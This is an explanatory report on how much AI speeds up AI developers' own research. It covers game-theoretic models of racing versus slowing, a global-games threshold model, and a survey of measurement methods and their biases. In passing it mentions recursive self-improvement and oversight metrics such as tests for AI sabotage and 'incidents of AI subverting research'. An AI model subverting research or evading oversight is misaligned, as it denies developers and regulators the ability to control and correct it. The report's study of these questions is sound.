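# Why AI developers might measure, or avoid measuring, how much AI speeds up their own research

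## The decision developers face and why evidence matters to it

Self-acceleration is the speeding-up of AI research by the AI systems that the research produces. The companies that train frontier AI models (developers) use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and that work goes into the next model. The size of the effect matters to a developer deciding whether to slow down, but measuring it takes money and staff time and can limit the developer's freedom of action. Economists have spent decades studying decisions in which several parties act on uncertain evidence, each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more precise evidence takes resources to obtain. They have mostly studied currency crises and bank runs, but the same theory can be used to ask whether AI developers will measure too little, whether they might all choose not to know,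 and what would change if a government made them measure.

The research speedup is how many times faster a developer's AI research goes with AI than it would without it. At a speedup of 2, a year's progress takes six months, and at 1.5 it takes eight. In a 2025 conversation transcribed in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, said the sign that his short timelines were on track would be a 50% rise, or even a doubling, in the productivity of making AI systems.

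Doubling the speed of one research activity speeds up research as a whole by less than double. Suppose coding takes up half the research year and AI doubles the speed of coding alone. Coding then takes three months instead of six, and the other work still takes six, so a year's progress takes nine months, a speedup of about 1.33. Amodei made the general point in Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he listed chips, chip manufacturing and training time among the parts of the AI development loop that AI cannot simply speed up.

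Self-acceleration is a matter of degree, and recursive self-improvement is its most extreme form. Anthropic reserves that phrase for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", as quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). People who debate the subject often use the phrase more loosely. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group on the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, which soon had to settle what the phrase meant. Conitzer notes that it "already seems true today" if the phrase covers a process in which AI does some steps, humans do the rest, and the whole process goes much faster.

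### Who can see a speedup, and who wants to know

For the most part, only the developer itself can measure how much AI speeds up its research. Conitzer, a game theorist who works at none of the frontier companies, tried the simplest test an ordinary user can run. He asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, then improved the result when he asked. The small model was still poor, and the exercise is weak evidence about whether a system could build a successor better than itself. He points out that more capable AI inside the companies surely works with far more computing power and fewer restrictions.

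A gap between a company's internal capabilities and those it shows publicly can also make restraint harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose internal capabilities become visible only after a lag. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the two to hold back together.

Rivals and governments would also like to know how much AI speeds up a developer's research, for reasons that differ from the developer's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient incentive to invest in reducing them. A developer that weighs only its own losses will value learning about a danger less than the public would. Fortune (2026) reports that the labs themselves want neutral, government-backed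 guidance that can verify a slowdown, and verifying one requires some measure of pace.

### Why slowing depends on others

Slowing here means reducing the pace of capability research, and racing means continuing it at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives an illustrative calibration in which three racing labs pass through the takeoff period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. A joint slowdown might provide that extra time, but a developer that slows alone gets little of it and falls behind.

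In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They believe no lab can step back alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries that September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Felstead warns that antitrust law might also prevent the companies from signing a pact to slow down.

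The table shows the problem as a choice that two developers make at the same time, without seeing each other's decision. Each cell gives the developer's payoff and then its rival's. The numbers are invented.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 6, 6 | −4, 0 |
| Developer races | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

If both developers slow down, each gets 6. A developer that slows down alone loses 4. A developer that races gets 0 whatever its rival does. Racing is "safe" only in that sense, because the baseline of 0 already includes any dangers a race brings.

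A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The table has two equilibria. If both developers slow, one that switched to racing would drop from 6 to 0. If both race, one that switched to slowing would drop from 0 to −4. In each of the other cells, at least one developer would gain by switching. Both developers prefer the equilibrium in which they slow. Economists call a game like this, in which each player wants to match what the others do, a coordination game.

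The equilibrium that results depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If a developer believes its rival will slow with probability p, its expected payoff from slowing is 6p − 4(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 0.4. This threshold, T, is the loss from slowing alone divided by the sum of that loss and the gain when both slow, 4/(4 + 6). The higher T is, the more confident a developer must be that its rival will slow before it is willing to slow itself.

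### Whether it really is a coordination game

Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Even certainty that its rival would slow down would therefore not stop a developer from racing.

Conitzer shows that whether a developer should start recursive self-improvement depends on the size of the danger. He sets the benefit of starting at 1 and the expected damage from one such process at r, which both developers suffer equally. If two processes do twice the damage of one, r = 3/4 gives a prisoner's dilemma, while at r = 3/2 not starting is best whatever the other developer does. If two processes are no more dangerous than one, because either all such processes end in catastrophe or none do, r = 3/2 gives a coordination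 game with two equilibria, in which both start or neither does.

That last case has the structure of the table above. Racing yields 1 − r whatever the rival does, slowing together yields 0, and slowing alone yields −r. The gain from a joint slowdown is therefore r − 1, the loss from slowing alone is 1, and T is 1/r. At r = 3/2, slowing is the better choice only if a developer thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow, but at r = 4 that threshold falls to one-quarter. Evidence that the danger is large thus makes a developer more willing to slow even when it has learned nothing new about its rival.

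Conitzer suspects that the right model lies between his two cases. In one such model, which he does not work out, a second process adds a fraction k of the damage of the first. Racing is better against a rival that races if kr is below 1, and against a rival that slows if r is below 1. If k is one half, racing is best whatever the rival does when r is below 1, and slowing is best whatever the rival does when r is above 2. When r is between 1 and 2, there are two equilibria, one where both race and one where both slow.

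Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar pattern in a much richer model, where two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at its own rate. Their results here apply to strategies that depend only on the current state of play. When risk is low, racing can be an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint cannot if the firms start out tied. When risk is intermediate, either can be an equilibrium. When risk is high, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to always race.

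For self-acceleration, the uncertain quantity is its true strength, θ, which nobody observes exactly. The assumption is that the higher θ is, the fewer developers must slow down for slowing to be worthwhile. At the lowest values of θ, slowing is not worthwhile even if every developer does it. At the highest values, a developer gains by slowing alone. In between, the outcome depends on what developers expect each other to do.

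There is a serious case against that assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race with a large prize for the winner and little for anyone else. It finds a "suicide region" in which firms press ahead even though they expect to end up worse off, and higher catastrophic risk widens this region. Self-acceleration might well create such a prize, because a developer whose research goes faster can use its lead to get further ahead. Evidence of a large speedup could then intensify the race. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the prize is left for whoever comes second, and no theorem establishes how much that is.

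The table also assumes that developers choose without seeing each other's moves. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on this assumption. In its model, stopping is irreversible, and when risk is high each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If firms immediately see when a rival stops, and each knows the other is rational, every equilibrium halts the technology at or before a fixed point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If news of a stop travels very slowly, neither firm ever stops in some equilibria. The pace of research inside a company is hard to observe from outside, so the present situation looks closer to the slow case.

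### What the chief executives said in Davos

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, came closest to describing his position as a coordination game. On a Davos panel in January 2026, he was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

Amodei's words are less clear-cut than some accounts suggest. Transformer credits him with the line "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world", and Fudenberg and Koh repeat the attribution in *Racing to Ruin*. The World Economic Forum's transcript and Gee's both attribute the line to Hassabis, who was replying to a moderator's suggestion that everyone should hope for slower progress. In both transcripts, Amodei says he wishes "we had five to 10 years", but that an enforceable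 agreement with geopolitical adversaries who build the same technology is very hard to get. He adds that he is confident he and Hassabis could work out the competition between them.

Such statements are weak evidence of whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and would say so. In a coordination game, they would also be willing to slow down once others did. Hassabis's answer, which was about advocating a pause, suggests such willingness but doesn't commit his company to anything. Axios quotes one sceptic, the New York legislator Alex Bores, on tech companies that say one thing in public and pay their lobbyists to do the opposite.

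### Three ways to end up not knowing

A developer may lack good evidence about its research speedup for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The numbers from the table help to distinguish these reasons. Suppose self-acceleration is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, the table holds. If it is weak, slowing down brings no benefit, and a developer that slows down loses 4 whatever its rival does. A perfect measurement would show which case is true.

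Developers can measure too little because whoever pays for a measurement gets only part of its benefit. Suppose two developers would both slow down based on what they now believe. Each would gain 6 in the strong case and lose 4 in the weak case, and the two cases are equally likely, so each averages 1. With a published result, they would slow down only in the strong case and average 3. The result is therefore worth 2 to each and 4 in total. If it costs 3, neither would pay for it alone, though both would gain by splitting the cost.

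Developers can also both end up not measuring without any agreement between them. Suppose the price of measuring falls to 1 and each result stays private. If each developer expects the other to race regardless, measuring is worth nothing, since slowing alone loses 4 whatever the result, so neither measures. If each expects the other to measure and to slow on a strong result, measuring brings 3 − 1 = 2 and not measuring brings at most 1, so both measure. Both patterns are equilibria, and the one in which neither measures would remain even if the price fell to a penny.

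Refusing free evidence is harder to explain. A developer that decides alone and unobserved cannot be worse off for having free evidence, because it can always ignore it. The evidence can hurt the developer only through other people or through its own commitments. For instance, a documented high speedup might trigger a pledge to slow down regardless of what rivals do, putting the developer in the −4 cell. Subsidizing measurement would not remove this reason to avoid it.

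### What theory exists

Economists have proved general theorems about how much players will pay for information in global games, which are coordination games where each player sees the true state with a small private error. A separate, growing literature models AI races. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, the firms already know how the risk depends on technology, so they have nothing to measure. Roussel and colleagues model two countries considering a moratorium on superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). They only conjecture that differing beliefs, and information about the other side's beliefs, would affect whether a moratorium is rational.

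The most closely related paper is *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, in which two competing labs each have a private warning system and decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose their evidence. Because a lab may suspect that its rival's warning exaggerates the risk, even compelling warnings can fail to lead to joint action. The abstract describes warning systems that the labs already have and does not mention labs paying for better ones.

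We know of no published model that combines costly measurement, global games and evidence of self-acceleration, though one may exist. An account of AI developers therefore has to apply general results to them. A theorem about global games holds for any players who meet its assumptions, but whether AI developers meet them is a matter of judgement.

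## How research speedups are measured and what measuring costs

Developers cannot measure AI's effect on their research as precisely as they want just by spending more, as players usually can in economic models of costly information. They need a comparison with research done without AI, but at a company where most researchers use AI every day, almost nobody works that way. Every measurement therefore has to include some estimate of how fast the research would go without AI, though developers sometimes make little effort to produce one.

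*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. It rates each one for feasibility, which covers cost and effort, and for sensitivity, roughly how much a company would mind others seeing the result. The table sorts all 14 by feasibility.

| Feasibility | Metrics that bear on how much research AI does, or how fast it goes | Metrics that bear only on human oversight |
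|---|---|---|
| High | AI performance on research tasks; staff surveys; computing's share of research spending | Tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Moderate to high | Computing power needed to reach a given performance; researcher headcount and performance; division of computing power among activities; lists of what AI may do without approval | |
| Moderate | Trials comparing people, AI, and both together; researchers' use of time | |
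| Low to moderate | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; defects in AI-made work; incidents of AI subverting research |

These ratings are judgements, partly informed by a workshop and a survey of people in the field. How easy something is to measure has little to do with how closely it reflects the research speedup. Computing's share of spending is easy to calculate, but it can rise because chips became more expensive or because the company began a bigger training run. Trials take more effort, and they are the only measure listed that is designed to observe people working without AI.

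### Trials with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random for each task whether the person doing it may use AI. Apart from AI access, the two sets of tasks differ only by chance, so the difference in average completion time estimates AI's effect.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes two such trials. In the earlier one, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks from their own work. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reported, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Dubach calls this 39-point gap between belief and measurement the most important number in the paper.

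METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new recruits submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to AI's effect on programmers' speed by then.

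METR had trouble measuring the speedup because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, since joining meant giving up AI on about half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they were leaving some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

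In a hypothetical example, a programmer has four tasks that each take ten hours with or without AI, and a fifth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 42, a saving of 30%. If the programmer withholds the fifth task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR gives other reasons to treat its estimates with caution. It had cut programmers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some programmers ran several AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) and worked on something else while waiting, so they could not say how long a task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026 and that its estimates of the speedup are probably too low, but it calls its data very weak evidence of the speedup's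 size.

A frontier developer could avoid the recruitment problem by ordering some of its staff to work without AI, but it would lose some research. Suppose it takes a tenth of its researchers off AI for three months, and that output simply adds up across researchers. The company would lose under 2% of the quarter's research if the true speedup is 1.2, and 5% if it is 2. The loss is largest when AI speeds up research most, which is also when the result would be most useful for a decision about slowing.

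Even a company-wide trial would underestimate how much AI speeds up research, because researchers without AI would still use tools and code that colleagues had built with it. Timing tasks also leaves out projects that nobody would have attempted without AI.

### Asking the staff

A survey takes a few minutes of each researcher's time, and Chan and colleagues rate it as highly feasible. METR's 2025 trial is the best reason to distrust the answers. Its participants had just done tasks with and without AI, and they still believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

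Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 staff members in its February 2026 risk report because its models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous research ability. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the problems with this approach.

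The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the odds at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put them at 1%. Staff read in the survey's opening line that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a particular safety level, and the heading over the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought both could nudge people towards low answers.

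Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic messaged only those five to clarify what they meant. Four ended up giving the lowest answer and one never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this a significant misstatement and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had no reason to think the messages had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

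METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. Its more fundamental objection was to asking whether a model can replace a junior researcher. A model that cannot do that might still run all the experiments while people choose the direction, which could make research much faster.

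A larger sample does not fix the problem with self-reports. According to gentic.news, a secondary source, Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, eight times as many people as in the February survey. The median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Like the February respondents, these staff had to guess what they would have done without AI.

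### Tests that outsiders can run

Anyone with access to a model can test what it can do. The best-known measure is the task horizon, the length of task a model succeeds at in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. To get the human times, METR hires programmers and times them, as Understanding AI explains. One task in its suite, speeding up a piece of trading software, takes them about eight hours. GPT-2's task horizon was about two seconds, and GPT-5's was around three hours.

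Measuring those human times is a large part of the cost, which grows because stronger models need longer tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. Some cheaper tests reached their limits sooner. One is CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from about 20% success in 2024 to exhausting the benchmark 15 months later.

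Task horizons describe a model working alone on well-defined jobs. They can show a developer that its models could do a lot of research work, but not whether that work is going any faster. Anthropic makes the same point about public benchmarks and concludes that evidence of a speedup has to come from inside the companies.

Another approach is to look for a bend in the trend of model capabilities instead of studying tasks. If AI is speeding up research, each new model should improve on the last by more, or arrive sooner. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded, the research organisation Epoch AI showed how to put scores from many benchmarks on a single scale and found that the method could detect rapid accelerations. Anthropic applied a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to its own models. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of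 notes on that exercise, Anthropic found an upward bend at Mythos Preview and attributed it to advances by human researchers.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations that would all produce the same bend. Anthropic had been behind on the index and may just have caught up. It may have used far more computing power on this model than on earlier ones, a jump it could not keep repeating. Training may be teaching models general skills that raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progress three times as fast, which Todd doubts. The method is also slow, because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, not what the model will add to the next one.

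### What the developers' own records show

The remaining methods use records that a company already keeps or could keep. Chan and colleagues suggest software that monitors researchers' screens and sorts their time into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. A steady shift from doing the work to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. Someone would have to build the software and persuade staff to accept it, and it would miss any thinking done away from a computer.

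Headcount is easier to get, and outsiders can estimate some of it from LinkedIn, but it is ambiguous. A company might hire more researchers as AI improves, because the work that only people can do becomes more valuable, or it might hire fewer because money is short.

Records of computing use are better, and companies already track them closely for planning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August, the company confined work on its Astra model to high-security research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Tracking Astra alone would therefore have shown a large slowdown, even though total computing use fell very little.

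The main drawback of a compute record comes from sharing it. Chan and colleagues rate this kind of record as highly sensitive because it would show competitors how much computing power a company has and how productively it uses that power. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing the computing power behind their main training runs in 2024.

For its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, Anthropic had its own models rate how much of each piece of AI research work AI had done, based on Slack messages and other internal documents. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led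 under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

Part of the rise from 1% to 26% in six months may come from the cutoff. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model would push many of them over it at once. Another concern is that AI systems are judging work that AI systems did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the difficulties that Anthropic acknowledges, along with the lack of a standard method across companies.

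OpenAI published its own figures eleven days earlier. It said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so it is hard to say what would have counted as missing the goal.

By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of agents' work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes.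 If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

OpenAI also counted experiments per active experimenter. The number was higher in August than in any month since the count began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal over that period. OpenAI says only that the rise is "correlated" with the use of its coding agents. Requests for help may be one of its more informative measures. Fewer researchers were asking for help in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team had ended its office hours.

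### Why the numbers disagree

These findings differ partly because they cover different people, months and models, but more because they measure different things. METR's returning programmers saved 18% of their time, a speedup of about 1.2 on those tasks. Anthropic's staff reported four times the output. Agents at OpenAI worked three times as many hours as people did. Only the METR figure comes from observing people work without AI.

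The share of work that AI does is a particularly poor guide to speed. Suppose AI leads 26% of a developer's research and makes that part ten times faster, has no effect on 10% of it, and collaborates with people on the other 64%. If collaboration saves no time, total time falls to 0.026 + 0.64 + 0.10 = 0.766 of what it was, a speedup of 1.3. If collaboration makes that work 1.5 times faster, the overall speedup is 1.8, and if it makes it three times faster, the overall speedup is 2.9. All three cases fit Anthropic's published shares, and nothing in the index distinguishes between them. The calculation also relies on the simplifying assumptions that each share reflects how long the work would take by hand and that the steps run one after another.

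The work that AI has not sped up limits the overall speedup, as in the earlier coding example. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects a similar limit on its research in general and says the overall pace of progress probably won't match its agent statistics.

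The law also makes late speedups hard to anticipate. If AI does 90% of the work in no time and people do the rest at the old pace, research goes ten times faster. At 95%, it goes 20 times faster, although the automation index has risen by only five points. Chan and colleagues warn that a single activity that needs people, such as choosing research directions, could hold back progress while every metric shows heavy automation. Automating that activity could then cause a dramatic acceleration that barely registers in the metrics.

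The thresholds in companies' safety frameworks add to the confusion because they use different baselines. Anthropic's policy refers to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which means doubling a historical pace. A research speedup of 2 means doubling the pace the company would manage today without AI. A company could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold just by buying vastly more computing power. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company could also have a speedup of 2 and only match the historical pace.

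OpenAI's "High" threshold compares a model's effect to that of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Google DeepMind's framework, as Chan and colleagues summarise it, recommends strong security for models that could "significantly accelerate" AI development. Even if developers published honest results against these thresholds, readers might not be able to tell which developer had the largest speedup.

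### Random error and shared bias

More money improves some of these measurements a lot and others hardly at all, depending on the kind of error. Random error comes from chance, such as which tasks happened to be hard or which 16 people happened to answer, and it averages out as the sample grows. METR's second trial roughly illustrates this. The interval was 47 points wide for its 10 returning programmers and 24 points wide for its 47 new recruits. In theory, nearly five times as many people should make an interval a little less than half as wide, which is about what happened, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

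A larger sample doesn't reduce a bias that its members share. If programmers in general overrate how much AI helps them, a survey of ten thousand will give a precise estimate that is too high. A larger version of METR's second trial would have had the same bias if its participants had kept withholding the tasks where AI helps most.

The two can be combined in a simple formula. Let each observation have a random error with variance σ², and let the instrument have a bias that nobody knows, with variance β². The average of n observations then has an error variance of β² + σ²/n, and its precision is

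τ = 1 / (β² + σ²/n).

If σ² is 0.25 and β² is 0.0625, both invented values, the precision is 3.2 with one observation, 8 with four, and 12.8 with 16. It cannot exceed 16, however many observations are made. A developer that spends 16 times as much therefore gets four times the precision, and any further spending could raise it by at most another 25%.

When several developers use the same instrument, each has its own random error, but they share the instrument's bias. In the example, the errors of two developers have a correlation of 0.2 if each makes one observation and 0.8 if each makes 16. Spending more on observations makes their measurements more accurate, but also more likely to be wrong in the same direction. If every developer copied Anthropic's index and used its own model as the rater, their results might agree closely largely because of shared bias.

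Developers can get past this limit by funding a different kind of measurement. A trial that loses its most AI-dependent tasks probably understates the speedup, and a staff survey may well overstate it, so the two together can bracket the true figure. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics for much the same reason. The gap between the two estimates is currently wide, and they don't yet properly bracket the speedup because no single group of people has taken part in both a trial and a survey.

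### Whether developers avoid measuring

There has been a good deal of measurement in 2026, more than one would expect if developers were avoiding the question. Anthropic has an index and says it will keep publishing it. OpenAI has published usage, success rates and experiment counts, and says companies should have to track their progress publicly. Google DeepMind has paid for outside work on detecting acceleration. Trials are expensive, but counting the hours that agents work costs very little, and companies have done a lot of it.

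Evidence on the automation of AI research is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chan and colleagues note that companies could understate how much of their AI research is automated for fear of government intervention, and that outsiders would find this hard to detect.

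METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, the fullest outside check so far, took about seven weeks. METR saw unpublished material, including the survey questions and some internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and found a misreported result. But the review depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not and made no redactions. METR wants to end such vetoes. Anthropic has since said that it will place outside evaluators within the company, with access comparable to that of its employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Bloomberg).

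Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give a reason the record might still fall short. A single lab may be reluctant to develop or share these metrics on its own because of competition and because of how regulators and the public might use them. They describe this as a collective action problem and suggest industry-wide commitments or government help in sharing information. Their argument is about incentives, and they do not claim to have found a company doing this.

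None of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published comes from watching their researchers work both with and without AI. That isn't good evidence of avoidance, because the comparison is hard for anyone to make. METR, which had no stake in the answer, tried it and got a result that it does not trust. Anthropic's survey is harder to excuse. It could easily have let respondents answer "under 1%" as well as "under 50%", which would have given the company a much better idea of what its researchers believed. The omission could be carelessness as easily as reluctance, and Anthropic did give METR the questions that revealed the problem.

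## How noisy evidence produces a slowing threshold

A developer that measures its own speedup gets an estimate with some error, and its rivals get different estimates with errors of their own. If slowing down is worthwhile only when enough developers do it, each developer has to consider its own estimate and also guess what its rivals have found and what they expect it to do.

Global games are the standard theory of such decisions. The economists Carlsson and van Damme introduced them in 1993, and *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) describes the textbook case. Citizens decide simultaneously whether to join an attempt to overthrow their government, which succeeds if enough of them join. If everyone knew exactly how strong the government was, a mass uprising and no uprising could both be equilibria. If each citizen has only a private, imprecise impression of its strength, there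 is only one equilibrium, in which citizens join if their impression of its strength is below a cutoff.

### The game, with "slow" in place of "invest"

In *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, Szkup and Trevino study investors deciding whether to put money into a project that succeeds only if enough others invest too. Replacing "invest" with "slow" turns their model into a game among AI developers. The theorems are theirs, but the application to AI developers is this report's, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

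Each of many small developers either slows or races. A developer that slows gets a payoff of 1 − T if the share of developers that slow is at least 1 − θ, and −T if the share is smaller. A developer that races gets 0 either way. At θ = 0.7, a slowdown holds if at least 30% of developers join it. If θ is 1 or more, it holds even if almost nobody joins, and if θ is below 0, it fails even if everyone does.

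Dividing the payoffs in the earlier two-developer table by ten puts them in this form, with T = 0.4. The examples here use a higher T of 0.6, so a developer slows only if it is at least 60% sure that the slowdown will hold.

All developers start with the same normal prior about θ, with mean μ and precision τ_θ. Each then receives a private signal equal to θ plus a normal error of precision τ, independent across developers. A developer's best estimate of θ is the average of the prior mean and its signal, weighted by their precisions. With μ = 0.3, τ_θ = 1, τ = 4 and a signal of 0.8, the estimate is (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3)/5 = 0.7.

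θ is a position on the model's scale and differs from the research speedup itself. A developer that measured a speedup of 1.3 would need some rule for turning it into the share of the industry that has to slow. None of the current measurements comes with such a rule.

### How private errors remove the second equilibrium

If every developer knew that θ was exactly 0.7, all slowing and all racing would both be equilibria, for the same reason as in the two-developer table. When each developer's evidence has a private error, developers can rule out one of these equilibria by reasoning inwards from the extreme cases.

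Suppose T = 0.6, signals have a precision of 16 (a typical error of 0.25), and the prior is flat, meaning that developers had no idea of θ before measuring. A developer that is at least 60% sure θ is above 1 will slow whatever it expects of its rivals, and being that sure takes a signal above 1.06. Every developer can work this out, so each knows that any rival with a signal above 1.06 will slow. Once θ reaches 0.83, those rivals alone are enough for the slowdown to hold. A developer therefore slows if it is at least 60% sure θ is above 0.83, which takes a signal of only 0.89. More developers get a signal that high, so the slowdown holds whenever θ is at least 0.73.

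The same reasoning also works upwards from low signals. A developer that is less than 60% sure θ is above 0 will race whatever it expects others to do, so every developer with a signal below 0.06 races. Because they all race, a slowdown must fail if θ is below 0.24.

| Round of reasoning | Slowdown must hold if θ is above | Slowdown must fail if θ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
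| 2 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Limit | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two columns meet at 0.60, so only one equilibrium remains. If it were common knowledge that θ is 0.7, the argument would fail at its first step, because no developer would have to allow for a rival that believes θ is above 1. With private errors, a developer whose signal is 0.7 must allow for a rival whose signal is 0.9, and that rival must allow for another whose signal is 1.1.

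Szkup and Trevino prove that, under a condition on precision given below, the game has exactly one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each developer slows if its signal is above a cutoff, and the slowdown holds if θ is at or above a threshold θ*. Their proof allows developers to have signals of different precision, with a separate cutoff for each level of precision.

### The threshold equation

If all signals have the same precision, two conditions determine the equilibrium values of x*, the signal at which a developer switches from racing to slowing, and θ*, the slowing threshold. Below, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.25.

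The condition for critical mass is that when the true state is exactly θ*, just enough developers slow. That share is 1 − θ*, so the share with signals below x* must be θ*:

Φ[√τ (x* − θ*)] = θ*.

The condition for indifference is that a developer whose signal is exactly x* gains nothing by choosing one way or the other. It must put probability T on the slowdown holding. Its beliefs about θ have mean m* = (τx* + τ_θμ)/(τ + τ_θ) and precision τ + τ_θ, so

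Φ[√(τ + τ_θ) (m* − θ*)] = T.

Solving the second condition for x* and putting the result into the first leaves one equation in one unknown:

Φ[ (τ_θ/√τ)(θ* − μ) + √((τ + τ_θ)/τ) · Φ⁻¹(T) ] = θ*.

With a flat prior, τ_θ is zero, so the first term vanishes, the square root becomes 1, and the equation reduces to θ* = T however precise the signals are. A developer exactly at the cutoff has no idea whether its measurement is high or low compared with its rivals'. It considers every share of slowing developers from none to all equally likely, so the chance that the share reaches 1 − θ* is θ*. The developer is indifferent when that chance equals T. Better instruments shrink every developer's errors together, so they don't help it judge where it ranks.

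### What better private evidence does to the threshold

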